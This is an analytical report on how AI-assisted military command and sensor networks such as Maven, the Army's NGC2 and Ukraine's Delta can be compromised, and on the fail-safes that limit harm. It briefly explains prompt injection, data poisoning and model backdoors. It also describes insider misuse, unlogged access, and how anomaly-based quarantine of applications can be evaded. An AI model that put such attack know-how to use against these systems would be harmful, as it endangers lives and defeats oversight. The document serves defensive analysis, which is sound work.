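# Compromise of AI-run military command and sensor networks, and the fail-safes against it

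## How AI is used in military command and sensor networks, and how they can be compromised

Command and control (C2) refers to the people, procedures and systems through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) define command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as changing those conditions as the situation develops. Both depend on a sensor network, a set of linked radars, cameras, satellites and receivers. Software combines their reports into one picture. Over the past decade, armed forces have given AI more of the work between the sensor and the commander. AI here mostly means models, which are programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

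A military command or sensor network is compromised when anyone reads, alters, controls or disables it without authorisation. The attacker may be a foreign power, someone inside the force, or a company that supplies the equipment. A fail-safe is any arrangement that limits the harm when a system breaks down or an attacker gets in.

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one map, uses AI to mark possible targets and rank the forces that could strike them, and lets a user order the strike from the same screen. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven is in use at all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that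 in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary gave officials until the end of the fiscal year to make Maven a formal programme with steadier funding. The Army is also building NGC2, a battle network for its ground units.

### One radar contact, from sensor to weapon

Suppose a radar on a northern coast detects a contact, an object not yet identified, 300 kilometres out to sea and approaching land at 800 kilometres an hour. This imaginary example follows the radar data through a real system, Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), which the US Air Force supplies to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that guards North American airspace. Where little about a step in CBC2 is public, the example describes how Maven, a fielded system, handles it.

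The radar sends out radio pulses. Their return time gives the distance, and the antenna's direction gives the bearing. Fixed signal-processing rules then discard most of the echoes from waves, rain and birds. Radars worked like this long before machine learning, and a crew still sites, adjusts and repairs them. With cameras, AI is used at an earlier stage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven's computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video for possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen.

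A data link carries the radar's report to a command post by radio, cable or satellite. Its messages have a fixed format, so the receiving computer can pick out position, speed and time. The link does not require AI. People decide which stations may join it and issue the cryptographic keys that stations use to recognise each other.

Software then works out which reports belong to the same object and merges them into a single track, a step called fusion. Say a second radar reports something a few seconds later and two kilometres away. The software calculates where the first contact should be by now and compares the two positions. If the gap is smaller than the combined error of the two radars, it treats the reports as one object and gives the more accurate radar more weight in placing it. If the gap is larger, it creates a second track. Operators watch for wrong merges, but there are too many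 reports for them to merge by hand. By September 2024 the Air Force had installed CBC2, which brings hundreds of radar and other feeds into one interface, in every NORAD air defence sector, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024). In 2024 Maven drew on 179 data sources in the US command for the Middle East alone, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen a good deal since.

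Classification then labels the track. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, uses the track's speed, height, route and radio emissions to compute a score for each possible label, such as airliner, fighter or cruise missile. NORAD says that CBC2 uses AI and machine learning to help decision makers follow the situation, but doesn't say which steps the models handle, so it is an assumption that CBC2 uses a classifier at this step. The roles are clearer in Maven, where the models propose labels and analysts review and validate them.

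CBC2 and Maven are both decision-support systems, software that sorts information and recommends actions to a person who decides. For the contact off the coast, such a system might recommend sending two fighters from the nearest base, or waiting and trying to reach the aircraft by radio. Maven compares the available forces by time to strike, distance and fuel. Its users can also ask questions of a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The Pentagon has announced AI agents for the same kind of work. These are models that carry out a task over several steps by using software tools themselves.

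The sector commander then decides. The value of this human step depends on how much time and attention people can give it. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every minute and a half. Individual decisions could have taken longer, since different teams can work in parallel. But the teams have also shrunk. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, some 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, though it gives no error rates. Having a few people confirm a lot of machine output at least creates conditions that favour automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

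If the commander sends the fighters, the order goes out over another link. DefenseScoop's *Air Force primed to deliver initial cloud-based C2 capability to Northcom, NORAD*, written before the first installation, described machine-to-machine connections for sending such orders. In the example, people still fly the aircraft and release any weapon, and a pilot can inspect the contact from alongside.

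### Six ways in

The same chain serves as a map of the places where an attacker can get at the contact.

| Way in | Where on the chain | What could happen to the contact |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor signals | Sensor | An attacker transmits signals that the radar accepts as genuine, and an aircraft appears where there is none |
| Corrupted data | Fusion, classification, recommendation | Someone alters the records, images or documents that the software uses, and a bomber matches an airliner's flight plan |
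| A tampered model | Classification, recommendation | Someone changes the model itself, and it mislabels one chosen type of aircraft |
| A breached device or network | Data link, and any computer along the way | An intruder reads, changes or blocks the radar's report |
| A misused authorised account | Wherever a person logs in | Someone with a valid login deletes the track or approves a strike |
| A supplier's access | Every step that runs on the supplier's product | A company, or a government with power over it, changes the software or withdraws the service |

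Spoofing, or sending false signals to a sensor, doesn't require breaking into any computer. The machines all work correctly on the false input, so searching them for intruders finds nothing.

Data poisoning changes a model's behaviour by corrupting the data it learns from. Prompt injection happens while the model is in use. An attacker hides instructions in a document or message, and the model follows them when it processes the text. A tampered model may also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour or access that appears only when a particular trigger or key is used. Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, but defenders have to look for poisoning in the data store and for backdoors in the finished model.

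Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains why decision-support systems are so vulnerable to bad data. These systems generally work better with more data, which tempts armed forces to combine their own sensor returns with commercial and public information. An adversary who cannot tamper with a military radar can still publish a forged document or a synthetic image and wait for the system to take it in.

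The number of people with authorised Maven accounts is growing. In September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000. On 1 October, a new licence opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Before that, only selected Marine commands had access, and only over a secret-level network, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Each new user is another person an attacker could bribe, threaten or trick. The number of users somewhat overstates the exposure, because Marines get accounts only on networks they already have permission to use.

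An insider is anyone with authorised access, including a contractor, who misuses it or is made to misuse it. A malicious insider might delete a sensor track for money or conviction, while a coerced insider might do so because someone is threatening their family. A careless insider means no harm but does something an attacker can exploit, such as lending a colleague their login or charging a private phone from a work computer. An outsider with a stolen password is not an insider, but in all these cases the system's log may show only a valid user doing permitted things.

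Palantir disputes some of the risk of relying on it as Maven's supplier. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government can remotely enter a customer's system and switch it off. He also said that the customer decides whether Palantir staff help to operate it. These are the seller's own assurances, and the lack of a remote off-switch does not rule out harmful code in a software update. NATO has bought Maven for its military headquarters in Europe, but in April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because he found it unthinkable that a private company's employees should have access to a national military database.

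### Four effects, and why a false picture is hard to notice

Attackers who get in by any of these routes can do four things. They can read secrets, such as what the radars can pick up. They can falsify the picture by adding, moving, relabelling or deleting tracks. They can make the service fail. Or they can take control, so that their orders move the fighters or fire the missile. One of these may make another easier, since an intruder who has read the picture for a month has a good idea which false track would look plausible.

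A lost picture is hard to miss because the screen goes blank or the time on the last report stops advancing, and the operator picks up the telephone. When the picture is falsified, reports keep arriving on time and in the right format, so software that only monitors whether data arrive will not detect the problem. Fusion can then hide the evidence, since people further down the chain see the merged track and not the false report that went into it. If ten headquarters draw on the same database, their screens agree, which looks like ten separate confirmations even though the data come from one source.

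Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system in which AI maintains the tactical picture for a group of warships, chooses which sensors to query next, and passes the picture from one watch to the next. They report no fielded system that works this way. A false track would be worse in such a system because it could influence which sensors the AI queries next, and the incoming watch would inherit it as settled fact.

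Before Maven, analysts might consult several disconnected systems, and even paper printouts from terminals in different places. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of these systems and that he wants a single thread of data from sensor to action. The older arrangement was slow, but it gave some accidental protection because a forger might have had to fool several systems separately. How much protection it gave depends on whether the systems drew on separate sources.

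An operator can immediately spot a clumsy falsification, such as a track that turns more sharply than any aircraft could. An operator who notices an outage within seconds may still mistake sabotage for a broken cable.

### Five fail-safes

An independent cross-check compares a report with a source that does not share its weaknesses, such as a radar on another frequency with its own link, a civilian air traffic controller, or a pilot looking out of the cockpit. A second screen that draws on the same database is not an independent check, because it would repeat any error in that database.

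A system that requires human confirmation acts only after a person agrees. A system with manual override acts automatically unless a person stops or replaces the action. If the operator is late or distracted, a weapon that requires confirmation does not fire, while one subject only to override does. Neither default is safe in air defence, because the contact may be an airliner or a missile.

Isolation disconnects a suspect part, such as a radar, an account or a model, from the rest of the network, which then loses whatever that part contributed. A fallback is a second way of doing the task when the main system cannot be used or trusted, such as voice radio, a paper plot or an older computer system. It requires equipment that still works and people who still know how to use it.

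The cross-check is important because a commander who sees the contact only on the falsified screen can confirm the strike in good faith. Nobody isolates a radar or uses the override without first suspecting that something is wrong.

### What the public record contains

A limited search of public reporting up to early December 2026 found no confirmed hostile takeover of an AI-run command system. The nearest case is a reported breach of Cloud One, the cloud service on which the US Air Force runs scores of applications, including the command system CBC2 and a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* reported the breach in late November, citing three people. One source said the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the whole platform.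 Reuters could not establish who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

The next day an unnamed person gave the Associated Press a milder account, calling the breach a minor nuisance that touched no mission-critical or classified system (ABC News, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, 2026). The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny the breach to CBS News (*U.S. Air Force cloud platform breached by hackers, report says*). IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked* correctly notes that the reports do not establish that anyone reached the air-defence or munitions applications. The case is therefore evidence of a way in, but not that anyone falsified a radar picture, let alone took control.

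ABC News dates the break-in to early 2026, while Reuters dates its discovery to about a month before its story. If both are right, the intruders went undetected for months. After the discovery, some users lost their administrator rights, and Air Force staff could not update applications already on the platform, just as the software industry was disclosing a batch of serious flaws. Closing off a suspect system as a fail-safe can therefore leave other vulnerabilities unpatched.

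Cloud One already used zero trust, according to UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust*, which relays Defense News. This security design checks every user, device and request and assumes that intruders are already inside. The Pentagon wants all its components to meet a baseline for zero trust by September 2027. Chris Finch, who works for a security vendor, argues in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* that the checks must cover the data as well as the users. Even so, confirming that a report came from the right radar does not show that the radar detected a real aircraft.

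UA.News also reports a Pentagon official's complaint that the information about Cloud One came from a leak. Other intrusions may not have leaked, so the absence of a confirmed takeover is weak evidence that none has happened. Secrecy also hides defences, and Richard and colleagues warn that classified programmes may already address weaknesses that look open from outside.

There is no confirmed takeover to study, so the cases that follow draw on related kinds of evidence. A past intrusion shows that attackers could get into a real system. A failure without an attacker shows what people do when their information is wrong, whatever the cause. A weakness found by a red team (authorised testers who play the attacker) is not evidence that any enemy knew of it. A laboratory experiment shows that an attack works on a particular model under the researchers' conditions, and a scenario shows only that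 somebody thinks a course of events is plausible.

Each case concerns at least one of the six ways in or the five fail-safes, in a command or sensor system or in the kind of model that such a system could use. The selection leans towards the United States, its allies and Ukraine. Homeland Security News Wire names Russia, China and Israel as adopters of similar systems, which may fail just as often even though their failures are less visible here. NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 involved automation that predates today's AI, but the people on duty had the same problem as the sector commander with the contact off the coast. A machine indicated an attack, and they had minutes or less to decide whether to believe it.

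## The US Army's NGC2 battle network: unchecked users and software

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a network meant to give US Army ground units, from a soldier with a tablet up to a corps headquarters, a shared picture of the battle. No public report describes an intruder in it. But in September 2025, about two months after the Army ordered a prototype, an Army technology official warned in a memo that an enemy could get into the system and stay there unnoticed.

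### One report, many applications

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes NGC2 as four layers. The transport layer carries data by radio and satellite, and the infrastructure layer provides servers and storage. The data layer holds the information that all the programs share. The application layer consists of the programs soldiers see on their screens.

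Colonel Ed Matthaidess of the 4th Infantry Division, which tested the prototype in Colorado, explained the data layer in *Inside Ivy Mass*, from the local television station KOAA. When a drone identifies a target, its report goes into the data layer, where a series of applications can use it. One of them, the artillery program AXS, lets an officer call for fire from something like a phone.

AI does part of the work before a report reaches its recipient. *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (ASDNews, 2025), apparently the manufacturer's own account, describes an exercise in autumn 2025 in which a drone streamed live video for software to search automatically for objects, and a radar that traces incoming shells back to the gun fed the same network. By July 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing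 its AI battlefield future*.

The manufacturer, Anduril, makes drones and military software. It leads the work on NGC2 at the 4th Infantry Division, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. Lockheed Martin, an older defence contractor, led a team that developed a parallel system for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

Suppose a drone reports an enemy rocket launcher beside a farm. An intruder who changes that one entry in the data layer shifts the launcher's marked position by two kilometres on both the gunners' and the planners' maps. An account with access to the data layer is therefore more useful to an attacker than an account on any of the older systems. So is a weak application, because even a minor program needs a connection to the shared data. The advantage depends on what the network lets each account and application do, and in September 2025 it set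 hardly any limits.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, who signed the memo, was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who judges whether a system's risks are acceptable. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo and published it first (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Reuters also saw it, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* carries the Reuters report with most of the detail.

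"We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of their security clearance or what their job required. A malicious insider in a supply unit, who needs to know how much fuel a battalion has, could also have looked up where its guns were. A foreign intruder would have gained as much from a supply clerk's password as from a general's. In a hypothetical division with 10,000 accounts, limiting fire plans to the 200 people who plan artillery fire would mean a thief needed one of those 200 accounts. Without that limit, any of the 10,000 would do, including that of the least careful person in the division. A clerk's account opening fire plans would not have looked suspicious, because the rules allowed it.

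Reuters reported that users could access and misuse sensitive information, but it did not say whether every user could alter it. The claim that the clerk could have moved the rocket launcher, as well as looked it up, is therefore an inference.

The prototype also kept no log of who opened or changed what, and when. An insider could have copied troop positions every evening without leaving a record for investigators to find. An intruder could have done the same from a stolen account, and the account's real owner would have had trouble proving their innocence. The lack of a log also makes recovery harder. If the division learned that an enemy had held one account for a week, staff with a log could list the entries that the account changed and restore them. Without one, they would have to distrust everything entered that week.

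The platform also hosted applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed, though some entries in such lists usually turn out to be harmless or impossible to exploit. An insider at a supplier could have added a hidden function to an application, knowing that the Army had not inspected it. A foreign intruder could have looked for an existing flaw that made the application run the intruder's commands. In both cases, the attacker's requests for data would have come from a program that belonged on the network, so they would have resembled its ordinary traffic.

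Chiulli concluded that an adversary was likely enough to gain "persistent undetectable access" that the Army had to treat NGC2 as "very high risk". Persistent access survives a restart or a changed password. The rating makes sense because the findings reinforce each other. An intruder can get in through a flawed application or a careless user, almost any entry point is enough because access is not limited, and no log records what the intruder does next. Fixing even one of these problems would have helped a good deal. A supply account that opened fire plans at three in the morning would have stood out in a log, and limits on access would have kept it from opening them.

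"Undetectable" may be too strong, since people monitoring the network from outside the platform might still notice a large amount of data leaving it. The rating was a judgement about what could happen to a prototype, not evidence of a breach. But an assurance that nobody misused the early prototype would also be weak, because the platform kept no record of its users' actions to check it against.

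### What the replies establish

When the memo became public in early October 2025, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and told Reuters that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the memo's main complaint, because whether a supply clerk can read fire plans depends on how the assembled system assigns permissions. The system could still let every user read them even if each supplier's code were sound.

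The most specific reply came from Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor. He said the memo was part of a process for sorting vulnerabilities by urgency and reducing them. In a fuller version of the Reuters story, carried by The Sunday Guardian, he said he thought only one application still had some vulnerabilities and that developers had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks. His remark was about applications and doesn't establish whether the Army had restricted what users could reach or begun to log what they did. Collins (2025), writing for the trade site Executive Gov, went further than Garciga and reported that the Army had "resolved" the risks.

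Later that month, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's senior staff officer for communications and networks, said at a conference that the Army was putting access controls in place, according to GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. But he also asked "How do we get attribute-based access control?" and how to label data to protect it. His questions suggest that the Army had not yet solved the problem, though he was talking about Army data generally, and NGC2 may by then have had some simpler restriction.

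The Army's best defence is that such memos exist to find flaws in a prototype before units depend on it, and this one did. Using the prototype outside a laboratory weakens that defence. On 16 September, eleven days after the memo, an artillery battery at Fort Carson in Colorado fired live howitzer rounds in the first NGC2 field exercise, according to a photo caption in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Anduril boasted of 26 live fire missions there, with crews using AXS beside crews using the old method. Army officials said they had fixed the problems immediately, dev.ua reported. But if one application still had vulnerabilities in October, it presumably had them on the day of the firing too, whether or not the gunners used it. The danger was probably small, because the range was closed and the crews alongside did not need the new software.

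### How the remedies work

Role-based access limits what the supply clerk can read or change. Administrators define roles and list the permissions for each, and the server checks every request against the list. With attribute-based access, which Rey wants, the server also compares facts about the user, such as clearance and unit, with labels on the data and with circumstances such as which device is being used. An artillery officer might then be able to change targets in their own brigade's area but only read those in the next one. Zero trust depends on checks of this kind, according to a planning document from the DoD, the US defence department.

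Labeling the data takes a lot of work. If a secret radar and an unclassified drone both contributed to the launcher's position, somebody has to decide who may see the combined result. Roles also change quickly in battle. When a commander is killed, the deputy needs the commander's access within seconds, and waiting for an administrator to grant it does harm too. Roles also don't stop an artillery officer who is the insider, because he can falsify a target using only the permissions his job requires.

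The remaining safeguard is the log, which needs to record the account, the device, the time and the value before the change. It has to be stored where users and ordinary administrators cannot edit it, or an intruder with enough rights will delete it. Someone also has to review it or set up software to flag unusual entries. When radio links are poor, a tablet has to save its entries and send them later, so headquarters may not learn of a strange login until after the fight.

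Code scanning addresses the applications by searching their code for known patterns of error and comparing their ready-made components with lists of published flaws. It is good at finding careless mistakes but much worse at finding a function that someone hid on purpose, because the code can look ordinary. Every update also needs another scan, and by 2026 an Army unit was writing code as well as the suppliers. MilitaryLeak (2026), in what appears to be Anduril's text, reports that the 4th Infantry Division built eight plug-ins on the network. One soldier used AI coding tools to make a vehicle maintenance program that writes directly into the Army's logistics system, so a serious flaw in that program could do damage outside NGC2.

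Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising the Army's command systems, told Axios that every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. If the Army does this consistently, it fixes the software problem Chiulli found. Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the memo. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, argued for scanning early because taking the finished system apart to scan it would take forever. He is right, and the same difficulty is a reason to worry about applications that got in before anyone had assessed them.

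### The quarantine and the tests of 2026

Automatic quarantine uses software to isolate a bad application that gets past the other safeguards. Monitoring software holds a description of which data each application normally reads, how often, and which computers it contacts. If an application departs from this pattern, the software cuts it off and keeps it for inspection. The software can do this in far less time than an officer needs to read the alert. However, an intruder who stays within the application's normal behavior may not trigger a quarantine. Cutting the connection also does not undo false entries the application has already written, so staff need the log to undo them.

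In July 2026 the Army invited reporters to Fort Irwin, California, where the 4th Infantry Division was using NGC2 in a simulated battle. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, a staff officer in the division, told Axios that during recent testing the monitoring tools had detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether it was compromised. Axios does not report what they concluded. An attacker, or a tester playing one, may have got into the application. It may also have had an ordinary bug, in which case the tools took a program away from soldiers during an exercise over a fault that a software update could have fixed.

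According to an officer whose division uses it, the mechanism has worked at least once outside a laboratory. Rangel did not say how many compromised applications testers had planted, how many of them the tools caught, or how many healthy programs the tools cut off by mistake, and one would need those figures to judge how well the mechanism works. This kind of quarantine acts on applications, so it would do little to stop a clerk from misusing a valid password.

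Ellis also described a change to how soldiers log in. An earlier version of the tablet software made them type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to let soldiers log in once while other checks run in the background. This probably improves security, since people tend to work around controls they cannot use. But it does not address Chiulli's complaint, which was about how much users could reach after logging in.

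The Army had already exposed the network to simulated attack. Before an exercise in Colorado in May 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that units would use electronic warfare and cyberattacks against each other and that soldiers would run the system largely on their own. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) later reported that the division had fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real-world threats. The Army did not disclose what the attackers tried, how far they got or how long they went unnoticed. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, and some kept whiteboard maps as backups, but neither fact shows much about how well the network would resist an intruder.

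On 29 July the Army declared NGC2 ready to expand to more units. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis calls it "functional but not optimized", and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argues that the biggest risk to national security is not moving fast enough. Chiulli had complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Driscoll has a point, because the old systems are slow and delays also kill people. But weighing the two risks requires knowing how likely a compromise still is, and the published exercise results don't help much with that.

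### Who has checked

Two Army organisations outside the NGC2 programme have examined the network. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, assessed it alongside the tests for about a year and passed its findings to the developers, its commander told Axios. The Army's test command reported on an exercise in January and February 2026. According to GAO, which reviewed that report, the command praised progress in all four layers and listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests. The evaluators therefore still had such a review ahead of them five months after the memo, although earlier checks for vulnerabilities may have taken place.

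GAO's audit, published in August 2026, covers how the Army is developing the network and whether it can afford to expand it. Its two recommendations concern the schedule and the cost. It is the most thorough outside review of NGC2 available, but GAO did not set out to test whether the Army had corrected the faults in the memo. According to The Washington Times (2025), a draft of the 2026 defence act would have withheld half of the development money until the Army secretary submitted a report. The newspaper described the aim as proof that the system works.

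An audit of Advana, another data platform shared by many parts of the Pentagon, shows what an outside check of access can find. MeriTalk reports that the office running Advana had approved 26 of 29 privileged users (those with extra rights) without accurate and complete request forms. It had also connected 78 of 387 source systems without first making data-sharing agreements. Advana is not a battle network, and these lapses don't mean that anyone broke in. But officials can easily overlook such routine failures in their own systems, and nobody has published a similar count for NGC2.

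At least Chiulli, who wrote the memo, is now in a better position to insist on one. By August 2026 the Army was listing Chiulli as its acting chief information officer (U.S. Army's *NETCOM showcases capabilities at TechNet Augusta 2026* (2026)).

### One data layer for the whole Army

Until June 2026, the two test divisions used different software for their shared data, one from Anduril's team and the other from Lockheed Martin's. The Army then made Anduril responsible for a common data layer, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners. This made Anduril's Lattice software the backbone at both divisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Lockheed Martin still adapts the applications for Hawaii, but they now run on Anduril's layer.

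A single data layer is easier to secure because there is less code to examine and a fix can go to every unit, but the same flaw may also exist in every unit. When the divisions ran different software, an enemy who had found a way into one data layer had to start again with the other. The change also makes the Army more dependent on one supplier, a danger that a later section discusses in relation to other companies.

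More units will soon receive NGC2. The Army's tentative goal is 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to GAO. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps, based in Texas, is receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers for now, and that its soldiers are handing in parts of a network dating from 2004. I Corps, which commands Army forces in the Indo-Pacific, is due to get all four layers, and software deliveries began in October.

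On 30 September Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to keep refining the common layer. Two weeks later the Army announced awards to nine companies for more applications that will run on it (Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Each application will need to connect to the shared data, so each will need the assessment that the outside software had not undergone as of September 2025.

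## Ukraine's battlefield tablets and the Delta system: intrusion through soldiers' devices

Nobody has publicly reported an intruder in NGC2. But Ukraine's soldiers have used comparable software in war for years, and hackers have repeatedly targeted the phones, tablets and passwords that give access to it.

Delta is the Ukrainian armed forces' shared map of the battlefield. It gathers reports from drones, satellites, surveillance cameras and electronic-warfare systems, according to The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*, and both commanders and ordinary soldiers can use it. By August 2023 it had passed a NATO review of its compatibility with Western systems such as the F-16 fighter, according to NPR's *Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations* (2023). Ukrainian units also use Kropyva, a mapping program from the volunteer organisation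 Army SOS.

AI can search drone video and propose markers for enemy vehicles on such a map, as the vision models do for Maven. The publicly known attacks on Delta targeted the device or password of somebody who already had permission to view the map, rather than an AI model. A thief with a stolen login can see every marker the login's owner could see, whether a scout or an algorithm put it there.

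### The artillery application and the howitzer losses

The earliest case is also the most disputed. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Danger Close* (2016) that a Russian hacking group had hidden spying software in an application for the D-30, a Soviet-designed towed howitzer. Yaroslav Sherstuk, a Ukrainian artillery officer, had written the original application, which cut the time for processing targeting data from minutes to under 15 seconds. He said that more than 9,000 artillery personnel used it. CrowdStrike found no sign that the application had ever been in the Android app store, and said that the hackers spread their altered copy on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014 through 2016.

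A gunner who installed that copy would also have installed X-Agent, a program that could retrieve the phone's communications and rough location. The location would be too imprecise for aiming at a gun, but a drone crew could use it to decide where to search. CCDCOE's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*, a summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, also says that Russian-backed separatists still needed drones to find exact positions.

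CrowdStrike originally wrote that Ukraine had lost over 80 per cent of its D-30s, a higher share than of any other artillery piece, and that the infected application might have contributed. The figure came from a blogger who cited the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank that publishes yearly estimates of the world's armed forces. IISS told VOA's *Think Tank* that it had never attributed the drop to combat. It said it had revised its estimates and reassigned some units to the airborne forces, and that most of the reduction came before the fighting started.

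In March 2017 CrowdStrike changed the figure to between 15 and 20 per cent of the pre-war D-30s, not counting a battalion that Russia captured more or less intact in Crimea. It also deleted the sentence that connected the malware to the losses, according to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017).

The correction removes the evidence that Ukraine lost any guns because of the malware, but CrowdStrike has not withdrawn its claim that the malware infected gunners' phones. The company published technical traces of the malware and said that others in the industry had confirmed them. Sherstuk called the report "delusional". Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense ministry denies reports of alleged artillery losses* reports that Ukraine's ground forces said their losses were far smaller and had nothing to do with hacking. Pavlo Narozhnyy, a technical adviser to the military,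 accepted that an infection was possible in theory but thought somebody would have spotted it.

Narozhnyy's argument is weak, because spying software works best when nobody notices it, and a crew under shellfire can't tell how the enemy found them. The consultant Jeffrey Carr raised a better objection, telling VOA that people outside Russia had obtained X-Agent's source code, so its presence did not prove who was behind the altered copy. The 9,000 people in the original claim were also users of Sherstuk's application, and CrowdStrike's published summary does not say how many of them installed the altered copy. An altered application very probably existed, but its effect on the battlefield is unknown.

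### False pages and false certificates in 2022

In August 2022 attackers built a website that imitated Delta. One of Delta's developers told The Record that one user logged in there, which gave the attackers that user's login details. An attacker with such details can log in to the real system as that user without finding a flaw in its code.

In early November, hackers took over the personal Instagram page of Valerii Zaluzhny, then head of Ukraine's armed forces, and announced there that they had hacked Delta. The Record reports that they had gained only limited access to its information, but Russian propaganda used the episode to spread stories about the system's security failures. The announcement may have helped Russia more than the access did, because soldiers who distrust Delta's map may stop consulting it or reporting to it. Without their reports, the map becomes less accurate even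 if no intruder alters it.

In the next attempt, in mid-December, Delta users received messages from a defence ministry employee's email account, which the attackers had hacked. The messages warned them to update their digital certificates, the files computers use to verify each other's identity. Careful users keep these up to date, so the request was plausible. Those who followed the instructions saw what looked like a certificate installation, while two programs that steal documents, emails and browser data installed themselves.

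An alert from CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, quoted by Security Affairs, lists password-manager databases among the file types that one of the programs looked for. A single infected computer could therefore have exposed the passwords to many accounts. CERT-UA attributed the attack to a group it tracks as UAC-0142. NPR attributes it to Russian hackers.

It is unclear how many people fell for it. A spokeswoman for the defence ministry's innovation department said that her colleagues respond immediately when a user is compromised and had contained the incident in its "preparation stage". The Record calls the December messages the first attempt to trick Delta's users, which is hard to reconcile with its own report of a false website. It first wrote that the attackers had breached the software, then corrected this to say that they had only targeted it. Ukrainian security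 experts complained to NPR that the government had not been open enough about what the hackers took.

### Captured tablets in 2023

On 8 August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had blocked an attempt by Sandworm, a hacking group controlled by Russian military intelligence, to enter the armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. The group had obtained Ukrainian tablets captured on the battlefield and planned to use their existing access to enter the system and spread malware. Illia Vitiuk, who led the SBU's cyber department, told NPR that some hackers had moved closer to the front to steal tablets. The Hindu notes that Russia has repeatedly denied such accusations.

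A tablet that Russian soldiers take from a dead company commander may hold saved passwords, stored messages, an offline copy of the local map and the digital key that identifies the tablet to the server. If the captors can unlock it, the server treats their requests as the commander's, and they can read whatever the commander could read. They can also study how the military software works and write malware to suit it, which, according to NPR, was one of the hackers' aims. If they can get malware onto a tablet that is still in use, it can scan the local network for other devices.

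The SBU found nearly ten pieces of malware. Three weeks later, security agencies from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published their own analysis, the NCSC's *Infamous Chisel* (2023). Some of the SBU's names for its samples, such as NETD and DROPBEAR, also appear among the components the agencies examined, so both were very probably looking at the same tools.

Infamous Chisel replaced a standard component of Android, so it survived restarts. About once a day it copied documents, photographs, message databases and the files of military applications, and every ten minutes it looked for configuration files. About every two days it listed the other devices on the local network, which the NCSC saw as a clear sign that the attackers intended to move on to them. It also opened a hidden connection that let a person control the tablet remotely. The copied files probably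 left through the tablet's own encrypted connection, so they would have resembled its normal traffic.

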